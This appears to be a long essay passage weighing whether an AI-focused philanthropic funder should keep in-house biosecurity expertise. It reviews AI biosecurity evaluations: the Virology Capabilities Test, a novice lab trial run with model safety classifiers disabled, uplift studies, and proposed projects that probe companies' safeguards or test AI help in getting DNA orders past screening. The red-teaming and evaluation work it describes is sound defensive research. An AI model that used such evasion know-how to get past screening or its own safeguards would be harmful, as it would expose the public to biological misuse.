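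Protecting people from two unrelated catastrophes is also worth slightly more than the sum of protecting them from each alone. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out because of AI and, independently, a 1% chance of dying out in a pandemic. Its chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. Removing only the AI risk would add 9.9 percentage points, and removing only the pandemic risk would add 0.9. Removing both would add 10.9, which is 0.1 more than the sum, because preventing a pandemic is worth more if humanity also survives AI. However, the extra 0.1 points is tiny compared with the other gains, and it would be the same if the people working on the two risks never spoke to each other.

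### Fields, grantees and the funder's own staff

Even when two activities are strong complements, one organization doesn't have to do both. A bakery needs flour, but it doesn't need to own a mill. To justify keeping specialists on staff, a funder has to show that the specialists themselves help its AI program, not just that biosecurity helps AI safety.

Fields can help each other without any one funder working in both. *Latest from the FMF* describes two examples from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies. The Forum supported the Virology Capabilities Test through its work with the AI Safety Fund, a grant program. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, are also funding a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices. AI safety researchers can use the results of both, even if their own funder doesn't employ a biologist.

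The biosecurity program also helped sustain a group that was useful for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* grants page lists $4 million in general support for SecureBio, which the AI program later paid to study how groups of experts do on the virology test. This is a good argument for funding SecureBio, but the AI program or another donor could have provided the money.

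The funder's own staff can help, for example when a biosecurity program officer spots a flaw in an AI proposal or tells the AI team which virologist to call. This may have happened with the SecureBio grant. At $37,000, the grant was probably too small to justify a long investigation, and a colleague who already knew SecureBio could have made one unnecessary. But Open Philanthropy's short description of the grant doesn't mention any advice from biosecurity staff, so this is only a guess.

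If another donor took over all of a funder's biosecurity grants and hired the whole team, SecureBio would still test AI models and other grantees would still stockpile respirators. Work in each field would benefit the other as much as before. The funder's AI program would lose only easy access to its former colleagues. That access is therefore the only one of these benefits that counts as a reason to keep the specialists in house, while the rest are reasons for somebody to fund biosecurity.

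The economist David Teece made the same point about companies. *Diversification, Industry Structure, and Firm Strategy* (Klein and Lien, 2009) explains his argument that two kinds of production may have reason to share a resource, but that this alone is no reason for one firm to own both, because two firms could sign a contract instead. If contracts are cheap to write and enforce, the combined firm may even do worse, because it is more complex and gives its managers weaker incentives. Klein and Lien apply the same reasoning to complementary activities, which a single firm needs to own only if separate firms can't get the benefits through a contract.

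Another economist, G. B. Richardson, distinguished activities that take similar skills from activities that are needed together, which also makes it less obvious that one funder should do everything. *Capabilities and Coherence in Firms and Markets* (Langlois, 1993) illustrates the distinction with a company that makes ink. The company could probably make clothing dyes too, because the work takes similar skills. Printing a book requires both ink and paper, but knowing how to make ink doesn't help much with making paper. Richardson expected companies to form alliances in cases like this, although he thought that very closely connected activities might still belong in one firm. Virology and machine learning are more like ink and paper, so an AI funder could form an alliance with a biosecurity funder, as the Frontier Model Forum did with Sentinel Bio.

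But advice about grants may be unusually hard to buy. *Towards An Economic Theory Of The Multiproduct Firm* (Teece, 1982) argues that firms expand into new products partly because they have knowledge that is useful elsewhere but hard to put into words and expensive to sell to others. A program officer's impressions of who exaggerates or which people work badly together are this kind of knowledge, and few people would put them in a written report for another organization.

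The questions are also hard to predict. Langlois gives the example of a secretary. Negotiating a new contract for every letter and phone call would be absurd, so an employer hires someone and decides the tasks as they come up. An AI grantmaker may have a five-minute question about biology three times a week. Asking a colleague is easy, but if each question meant finding and paying a consultant, the grantmaker would probably stop asking.

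Outside advisers may have conflicts of interest too, especially in a small field. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* quotes an estimate by Chris Bakerlee that only about 160 people work full time on the most extreme biological risks. Many of the best-informed outsiders will know the applicants, compete with them for funding, or hope to apply for grants themselves. A program officer may also have friends in the field, but their salary doesn't depend on winning the next grant.

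These are good reasons for an AI funder to employ a biologist, but weaker reasons for a biosecurity program as large as Coefficient Giving's, since the biologist could join the AI team. A defender of the whole program could answer that making grants keeps biologists well informed, because applicants bring them new ideas, grantees tell them what went wrong, and experts return their calls. A biologist who only advised the AI team might know much less about the field after a few years. This seems plausible, but it supports only a program large enough to keep its staff in touch with the field, which could be much smaller than the present one.

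Keeping the specialists also helps only if they have time to give advice, since they can't spend the same hour on two programs even when the same knowledge is useful to both. Klein and Lien trace many economies of scope to spare capacity, such as a truck that a firm needs but doesn't fill. Similarly, a program officer with a quiet week can help the AI team while taking almost nothing away from their own program. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity staff are unlikely to have many quiet weeks, given that staff time is now the main limit on their work. Suppose their advice still raised the good done by AI grants from 100 units to 112, but giving it reduced the good done by the biosecurity program from 20 units to 6 instead of 16. The two programs would then do 118 units of good together, compared with 120 without the advice, for a joint surplus of −2.

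## The case for specializing in AI

If biosecurity staff can help the AI team only by neglecting their own grants, a funder that puts AI first may wonder why it has a separate biosecurity program. It could run a single AI program and bring in other experts only when the AI team needs them to evaluate a grant. For example, the team would hire a virologist, or pay one for a week's advice, to judge a proposal for testing whether AI models help people make viruses.

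Such a funder could still buy respirators for pandemics if they did more good than the same money would do elsewhere in AI safety. But it would stop reserving money and specialists for grants that fail this test.

### The expected-value argument

In 2016, Karnofsky set out the basic argument for backing a single cause, before arguing against it. He compared GiveWell's top charity at the time, which could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, with campaigns against cages on egg farms, which could spare over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better, the campaigns provided the equivalent of a full year of hen life for one cent. To someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's, the campaigns would do 10,000 times as much good per dollar.

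Suppose the funder thinks this view of hens has only a 1% chance of being right. The campaigns still do 100 times as much good on average, so a funder that wants to do the most expected good should give all its money to them, even though the view is probably wrong.

Investors avoid bets like this because losing could ruin them, but Karnofsky pointed out that a charitable funder faces no equivalent of bankruptcy. Spreading its money so that at least something works would mostly protect the funder's own record, since success elsewhere doesn't help the people who die in a catastrophe.

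*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* reaches a similar result formally. A funder that follows its best estimates (the Bayesian rule) puts all its money into one cause, while a funder that guards against the worst case (the minimax rule) splits its money equally. The essay finds that a rule of thumb, dividing money in proportion to each cause's estimated value, comes closest to the ideal allocation. Under that rule, a funder that thought AI nine times as valuable as biosecurity would give biosecurity a tenth of the money.

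The argument for funding a single cause is strongest when causes differ enormously in cost-effectiveness, as helping hens and helping people can. The difference between AI and biosecurity is probably much smaller. Both programs try to prevent the same kind of disaster, so they differ mainly in how likely the disaster is and how much a grant can do about it. A funder might reasonably think AI is ten times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but would need unusual confidence to think it is 10,000 times as dangerous.

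### A higher funding bar

Defending a program as useful to AI safety also changes what it competes with. In a 2026 debate on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* contrasted forecasting, whose results people dispute, with successes such as malaria prevention and cage-free campaigns. One commenter replied that these were the wrong comparisons, because most of the money for forecasting would otherwise go to work on AI and other long-term risks.

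That reply strengthens the case for forecasting only if the new comparison is easier to win. A program that once had to fund the best forecasting projects now has to show that they are better than the next AI safety grant. That is harder to show if AI safety has better unfunded projects than most fields.

The example below uses invented numbers. A biosecurity program is considering four grants of $10 million each. Its old funding bar was 10 units of good per grant, and the AI program's bar is 20.

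| Proposed grant | Good done in biosecurity | Help to AI safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator stockpile | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Virology tests for AI models | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Wastewater monitoring | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Training for biosecurity researchers | 12 | 3 | 15 |

All four grants pass the old bar on their biosecurity value alone, so the program spends $40 million. At the AI program's bar, only the respirators would pass on that basis. The virology tests also pass if the funder counts their help to AI safety, but the budget still falls to $20 million. Complementarity keeps one grant in the program, but the higher bar that came with it excludes two others. If the funder counted only the help to AI safety, none of the four would pass.

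This argument matters for programs with protected budgets. A funder that compares all its programs on one scale already uses the higher bar. Sempere (2023) criticizes protected budgets in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, because if a funder divides its money among worldviews and lets them bargain, the result depends partly on who negotiates best. Sempere suspects that funders would do better to estimate how much they value results in different causes and then pursue the greatest total value. Coefficient Giving tries to equalize returns within its causes but only sometimes across them, so some of its programs may still have lower bars than others.

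Coefficient Giving's decision to close its Forecasting Fund may be an example. It gave no reason for moving its key forecasting grants to other funds, including its AI fund. One participant in the forum debate thought the move would make the grants more useful, since staff would presumably judge them by the same criteria as the other grants in each fund. Another put the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, and the critic who started the debate expected at least $5 million a year to continue. If these guesses are about right, forecasting could remain part of AI safety grantmaking with a much smaller budget.

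### Grantmakers' time

In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger writes that different kinds of grants compete for "scarce grantmaker time", whereas the argument so far has treated money as the scarce resource. Staff can give more to existing grantees or help start new organizations. Starting an organization takes far more work per dollar at first but may bring greater benefits later. Berger warns that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 if staff concentrate on this slower work.

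In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. When the organization hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually sits in an account for another year. It also closed a call for AI proposals so that staff could spend more time creating new grantees. At $30 million each, five new AI grantmakers would move as much money as the whole biosecurity program had directed by September.

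When a funder has more money than its staff can grant, it should compare programs by how much good each grantmaker does in a year, which can reverse a ranking based on good per dollar. Suppose a biosecurity grantmaker moves $15 million a year and does 4 units of good per million, for a total of 60. An AI grantmaker moves $30 million a year and does 3 units per million, for a total of 90. Biosecurity does more good per dollar, but the funder would gain 30 units a year by moving the biosecurity grantmaker to AI.

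Not everyone accepts that the shortage is so severe. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 were full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, and wondered why that wasn't enough. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio left out people who could join the field if they were funded. Muehlhauser was recruiting at the time. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours also expects much of the new money to take years to spend, but its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

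Another commenter listed five organizations that could use more money right away. Muehlhauser replied that some good groups want funders other than Coefficient Giving, some are waiting for a grantmaker to look at them, and some would use extra money well but not well enough to clear the bar. The last reason suggests that the AI bar is an obstacle even for AI groups.

Coefficient Giving has since sped up its approvals, and its AI safety giving has grown sharply despite Berger's warning. A funder can therefore relieve some of the shortage without closing its other programs.

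### The Long-Term Future Fund

In August 2026, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced that they were closing it. The fund belonged to EA Funds, which is part of the nonprofit Centre for Effective Altruism. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants, totaling just under $35 million, many to people and projects that had never had a grant before. It could pay for almost anything that might improve the long-term future, though in recent years it had mostly funded work on AI risk.

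EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place. The new fund supports technical AI safety, AI governance, and work that helps them, such as forecasting. For now, it will support biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they overlap with AI, because it sees fewer opportunities in those fields and has "limited in-house expertise".

The old fund's managers had reasons other than specialization for closing it. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explains them in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (Parikh, 2026). The managers had other work that seemed more valuable. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors fund projects together. Some of the grants Parikh found most exciting, such as those to individuals and companies, also created legal risks for the Centre. Parikh mentions the new fund's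 narrower scope only in a footnote.

Parikh also disagrees with Muehlhauser about what the field lacks. Parikh thinks that to spend billions of dollars well, the field needs people who notice important things others have missed more than it needs extra hours of evaluation. Parikh believes full-time grantmakers rarely develop that kind of judgment because they spend too little time building organizations or doing technical work. The Long-Term Future Fund therefore relied mostly on part-time grantmakers who spent the rest of their week on work like their grantees'. If Parikh is right, moving biosecurity staff into AI grantmaking would add hours of evaluation but not much of the judgment the field needs.

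The fund got its expertise from people with other jobs, which is some support for bringing in knowledge when a grant needs it. But the managers didn't think they could pass that expertise on. They closed the fund instead of giving its name to a new team, because its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. They planned to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money largely themselves, and to give the new fund about $0.9 million to start with.

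The new fund has a full-time team and typically makes grants below $150,000. It started with about $1 million, so it could hardly have afforded a biosecurity team as well. A funder that gives away $1 billion a year can afford one, so it can learn little from this case.

### If returns fall quickly

Karnofsky's main reply to the expected-value argument was his guess that ten times as much money does only about twice as much good. The guess also implies how a funder should divide its budget. If it holds at every level of spending, the good that a program does is proportional to its budget raised to the power 0.3. The funder does best when one more dollar would do the same good in either program, which happens when

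AI budget ÷ biosecurity budget = k^1.43

Here k is how many times as much good the AI program would do as the other program if their budgets were equal. The table applies the formula to a funder with $1.1 billion for both programs.

| k | AI budget | Biosecurity budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $802 million | $298 million |
| 5 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 10 | $1.06 billion | $39 million |
| 100 | $1.098 billion | $1.5 million |

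A funder that thinks AI is ten times as good a cause as biosecurity should still spend $39 million a year on biosecurity, which is easily enough for a team. If it thinks AI is 100 times as good, the $1.5 million left for biosecurity would barely pay for a team, and the funder might as well specialize. Coefficient Giving's spending in 2026 would suit a funder that thinks AI is about three or four times as good, although nothing suggests that its staff use a formula like this.

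The formula overrates small programs because it ignores other biosecurity funding. Governments and other donors have already funded many of the most obvious projects. But other donors are also moving into AI. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, reports Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. Hughes-Smith cautions against relying on those figures, since many rich people who promised to give have been slow to do so. EA Funds also expects much more money and worries that AI safety has too few organizations to use it. If the money arrives before there are enough organizations, the bar for AI grants will fall.

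### Specialists who wouldn't switch

The argument from grantmakers' time depends on biosecurity staff moving to AI if their program closed. A good biosecurity grantmaker could probably learn general AI grantmaking, since Muehlhauser says those roles often suit people straight out of college. But someone who has spent ten years on pandemics may prefer to keep working on them for another employer.

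In the earlier example, a biosecurity grantmaker did 60 units of good a year and an AI grantmaker did 90. Suppose the funder closes a biosecurity team of four, one person moves to AI, and the other three leave. The funder gains 90 units a year in AI and loses 240 in biosecurity. With these figures, closing the team makes sense only if more than two-thirds of its members would switch and do as well as other AI grantmakers. The loss would be smaller if those who left did equally good work elsewhere, but they might not have a large funder's money to work with.

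Cutting biosecurity jobs also wouldn't necessarily make it easier to hire for AI. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient Giving wants for AI roles could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Few of these people would otherwise work in biosecurity grantmaking.

Even so, senior leaders have to supervise a separate program, which takes some time they could spend on the AI program, even if the specialists they supervise would never make AI grants. Muehlhauser says that a shortage of experienced managers limits how many junior people the AI teams can hire.

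### Dangers outside AI

An AI-only team might also miss a serious danger unrelated to AI, such as mirror bacteria. Scientists might one day build these from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, and immune systems might fail to recognize them. Berger's letter praises Snyder-Beattie, the biosecurity lead, for recent work on reducing this risk. An AI team would have had little reason to investigate mirror bacteria, although it might have read about the danger once biologists warned about it.

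Coefficient Giving's explainer on spreading its giving argues that staff who start from different assumptions help guard against blind spots. A funder that has decided AI matters most could accept missing a few dangers in order to concentrate on it, but would also find it harder to check that decision. The Transformative AI Fund avoids most biosecurity work because it sees fewer opportunities there and has little expertise. These reasons may be connected, because a team without biosecurity specialists will probably find fewer good biosecurity projects even if they exist.

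## What biosecurity expertise has contributed to AI risk work

If biosecurity specialists help AI safety as much as their defenders think, knowledge of biology should already have changed what people believe or do about AI. The best place to check is research on whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Biologists have written most of the tests in this research, and they still disagree about what the results mean.

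### Why AI companies test for biological misuse

Few people know how to work with dangerous viruses, which has probably helped to keep biological attacks rare. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) puts the number of virologists from top programs at a few hundred. If one person in ten million wanted to start a pandemic, a group of 500 virologists would almost certainly include no such person, but the 300 million users of an AI model would include about 30. Those 30 would be far more dangerous if the model could give them something close to a virologist's skill.

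A company that finds this danger in a model can train it to refuse certain questions, add a misuse classifier (software that detects dangerous requests), or give full access only to vetted researchers. AI Frontiers warns that these safeguards can take months to build, so a company needs to know early whether it will need them.

Test results have already affected at least one model release. In 2025 Anthropic tested uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices got notable help with acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

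### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. They built it with 57 virologists, who tried to write questions that nobody could answer with a quick internet search and based many of them on problems from their own experiments. Many questions include a picture.

Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries, and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000.

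Virologists also took the test, answering questions in their own specialties that they hadn't helped to write or review. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, then a new model, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*.

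Several older models had already outperformed most of the experts. GPT-4o scored higher than 53% of them, and o1 was close to the 90th percentile. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* notes that public models had been ahead of experts for many months before the test could show it. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold.

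An earlier benchmark of weapons-related knowledge mostly covered concepts, so a high score left doubt about whether an AI model could help with practical problems. The Virology Capabilities Test removed much of that doubt, at least for written advice. The Center for AI Safety says the test also led the AI company xAI to add safeguards to its models, but the Center helped build the test and isn't a neutral judge of its influence.

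But a high score shows only that a model can answer a virologist's questions. A beginner with the same model may not know what to ask, or may be unable to carry out the advice.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a randomized trial to test whether AI models helped beginners in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial, which is the largest public one of its kind.

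The team recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had spent no more than two weeks on the relevant kinds of lab work. Most were undergraduates, and half of them studied biology or a related science. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI models. The team then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety classifiers turned off.

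Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with no technical instruction from the staff, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team kept the tasks separate and used low-risk materials. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so, compared with four of the 77 with AI models.

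| Task | Internet alone | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid accurately | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference on the main measure could easily be due to chance, since one or two more successes would have reversed it. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference was clearest in keeping cells alive, where people with AI models also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference on that task was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

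Because so few people finished, the team later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The best estimate is that AI models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI models might therefore have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. A fivefold effect on the average beginner looks very unlikely.

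A moderate effect is still quite possible. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI models and 40% with them, but the true rates were far lower. Hong and colleagues calculate that at those lower rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect that would still be useful.

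### Why the benchmarks had suggested more

The virologists wrote their questions in technical language and included the details that matter. A beginner with a failed experiment often doesn't know which details matter, and can't tell a good answer from a wrong one stated confidently. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI models never uploaded a picture, even though that is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something by hand. Between the second week and the last, people with AI models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

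A reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND suggests that tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, only partly explains the result. Many readers had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on such knowledge. The reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), examined a planning step in the DNA task that people could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got this step right. Only 12 of them finished the task, so it looked as if most had failed at the hands-on part.

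According to the reanalysis of the participants' notebooks, only 29 had started the hands-on part with a workable plan. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the AI models. The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so 41% could be too high for beginners in general. But if bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models would remove that obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

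SecureBio scientists make a broader version of this argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). They separate routine laboratory skills, which many students and amateurs acquire, from the judgment needed to solve new problems, which can take years to develop. They think biosecurity professionals overestimate how much of a barrier the routine skills are. The trial partly supports their view, because more than half of the people without AI models kept cells alive, a task the team had expected to be difficult. But most participants failed at the harder tasks, and only a new trial can show how much today's models would change that.

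This disagreement illustrates what biologists add. After o3 beat 94% of virologists, it took people who understood the laboratory work to design a trial that tested whether any user now had a virologist's abilities. It also took their knowledge to read the notebooks closely enough to question whether the trial showed that chatbots were harmless. Someone who knew only machine learning could have accepted each conclusion in turn.

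### Righetti's lessons from the trial

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, has written about what he learned from it. He works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions about it, and several people lowered their estimates of the current risk. The trial also measured what beginners can do without AI, which researchers had disagreed about.

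Companies could once argue that a model was fairly safe because it did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Now that models do better than experts on most of them, Righetti thinks companies need trials with real people. But a careful trial takes many weeks, and a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the faster tests used in between are still a good guide.

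This would work only if companies could strengthen a model's safeguards after release. Righetti acknowledges that they can't do that once users have downloaded the model.

The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Money was therefore less of an obstacle than finding people who could run such a trial, especially people excellent at operations. Four people had to concentrate on it for more than a year to design and try out the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit the participants and keep a laboratory running.

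A large funder can easily afford $1.9 million, but it has to recognize a team that could run such a trial, and a biosecurity specialist's contacts would help with that.

Righetti also warns against treating one trial as conclusive. Many participants were slow to learn how to use AI models, and other people may build tools that make the same models more useful. Companies should therefore develop and test safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

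### Who paid for the evidence

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial, which is the most informative study of AI and laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues don't list Coefficient Giving among their funders, so the trial doesn't show what Coefficient Giving's grantmakers contribute.

SecureBio staff helped design and run the trial, and one of them sat on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough to be included in part of the analysis. SecureBio also co-built the Virology Capabilities Test and took part in the reanalysis. General support from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program probably helped it do some of this work.

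The program can therefore claim some credit for the evidence, but no published account shows Coefficient Giving's own biologists changing a decision by its AI team. They may well have done so, since such advice is rarely made public.

### Later studies and the question of experts

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at SecureBio, tested 57 people with little biology experience on work that can be done at a computer. The questions and longer problems came from eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some participants could use several AI models and others only the internet, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

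AI models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90% of the people using AI models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

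Several of the models were the same ones that Active Site used, so better models can't explain why the effect was so much larger. The most likely explanation is that an AI model can do much of a computer task itself, while in a laboratory it can only advise the person doing the work. In the one set of tasks where AI models didn't help, participants had received the most important scientific paper. This suggests that the models may have helped mainly by finding the right information, although a mistake in the instructions also affected that result.

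*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten beginners worked with or without an AI model. There were signs that the model helped, but the study was too small to settle whether it did.

AI agents, which can use software and carry out long tasks by themselves, may make the human beginner less important. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks that require both biology and programming, and all the agents did better than the median expert. The experts weren't a very demanding comparison, since they averaged only 20% to 33%, partly because of programming mistakes. But in three laboratory runs, an AI model wrote code that made a robot do a routine job correctly, with a human assistant to set it up. Major AI companies have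 already tested their models on this benchmark, which is another SecureBio project.

Companies also ask biologists for help with their own trials. The AI company Reflection tested whether its new model gave a novice more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to recreate a dangerous virus. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), two outside experts helped decide what a workable plan would need and how much each part should count. This trial covered only planning, but Reflection was also in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Comparing a model with its rival shows whether releasing it would add to the danger, but not how much danger the rival has already created.

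Almost all of these studies are about novices, and some critics think that help to experts matters more. Some of the best-known biological attacks and plots involved people with scientific training. A US Army biodefense researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had graduate degrees in science. Experts can also notice bad advice and ask precise questions, so they should be able to get dangerous help from an AI model well before novices can. If companies add safeguards only when a trial shows that novices succeed, they may act too late.

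In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists wrote plans to cause a biological catastrophe. Those using its model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with the internet alone, although even the best plan wasn't fully workable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighboring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the relevant field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with problems. Researchers have also used AI to produce new viruses, and Guerra (2026) treats this as a reason to build several layers of defense now in *Newly created viruses are a warning*. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported work on biological weapons, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*.

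The best reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in ten million wanted to start a pandemic, as in the earlier example, a country with 200,000 biologists would probably have no such expert but could have dozens of such novices. However, experts are surely much more likely to succeed, which weakens this reply. A sensible funder would want to know about both groups, but funders currently know much less about experts working in a laboratory.

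A trial with experts would be harder to run. METR explains that experts are difficult to recruit and that there is no obvious way to score work on something new. The research would also need stricter oversight, because it could produce dangerous knowledge. Coefficient Giving has invited proposals for such tests, and judging them will take people who understand these difficulties.

### How much of the biosecurity program depends on AI

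The 2026 call for biosecurity proposals gives the best picture of what the program wants to fund. Coefficient Giving listed 28 examples of projects that might interest it, under four headings: reducing the spread of disease, technical safeguards and governance, policy, and building the field. The table sorts the examples by how closely they relate to AI, though a few could reasonably go in a different row.

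| Relation to AI | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Needs knowledge of AI | Tests of AI models, misuse classifiers, attempts to get past AI companies' safeguards | 6 |
| Serves both fields | DNA synthesis screening, rules for both AI and mirror bacteria | 3 |
| Useful whatever AI does | Respirators, cleaner air, warnings about mirror bacteria | 19 |

The six projects in the top row need both biology and machine learning expertise. One is a misuse classifier, which has to block requests for dangerous help without blocking a student trying to understand a vaccine. Biologists know which requests are dangerous, and machine learning researchers know how to train the classifier and how users might trick it. Another project would measure how quickly models that anyone can download are catching up on skills relevant to biological weapons. A third would look for ways to stop developers from using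 an older model's answers to train those skills into a new one.

DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA check their orders, is the best example of work that serves both fields. The company's software compares the sequence a customer orders with sequences known to be dangerous, such as those from viruses that infect people. If there is a close match, the company can check who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA (a know-your-customer check), and refuse the order if necessary.

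Biologists have to decide which sequences belong on the list, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company will keep delaying ordinary research if the list is too long, and may let a dangerous order through if it is too short.

AI makes screening harder because it could help a customer get an order past the software. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, AI agents did worse on a task of this kind than on the other two tasks but still beat the median expert, and several newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused to attempt it. AI could also help find and fix weaknesses in screening, which is one of the projects Coefficient Giving suggests. Another would campaign for laws that require screening. People who work on screening therefore need to follow what AI models can do, and AI companies benefit from screening as another barrier if their own safeguards fail.

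The remaining 19 projects would make sense even if AI progress stopped. They include a cheap device for checking how well a respirator works, a room disinfectant that is easy to store, and advocacy for portable air cleaners. The program has already supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiling protective equipment for workers who keep essential services running, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings scientists together to deal with the risks of mirror bacteria. AI could make some of these projects more urgent by making an attack more likely, but a grantmaker wouldn't need to know much about AI to choose a good respirator project.

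By this count, complementarity covers 9 of the 28 examples, or about a third. Its share of the money may be smaller, since tests are cheap compared with stockpiles. Two trials a year at the cost of Active Site's, plus a new benchmark at the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test, would come to $4.2 million. That is less than 3% of the $150 million the program had directed by September 2026. Classifiers, screening and regular attempts to break companies' safeguards would cost more, but even at ten times the $4.2 million, all the AI-related work would come to 28% of that total.

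Sorting grants by their stated purpose may understate their value to AI safety. The $4 million for SecureBio was general support rather than payment for tests of AI models, but SecureBio later produced some of the most widely used tests. A grant that trains biologists could also help AI safety years later. A stockpile of respirators is much less likely to do so, and protecting people in a pandemic would have to justify its cost.

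## What forecasting expertise has contributed to AI risk work

A laboratory trial can measure how much AI models help beginners, but a funder still has to judge how much the result should change its estimate of the danger, how soon more capable models will arrive, and how much a safeguard would help. Forecasters try to answer such questions with probabilities. Some of their most detailed work on AI risk concerns biological weapons, so we can compare their contribution with that of biologists.

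### How much AI could raise the risk of an epidemic

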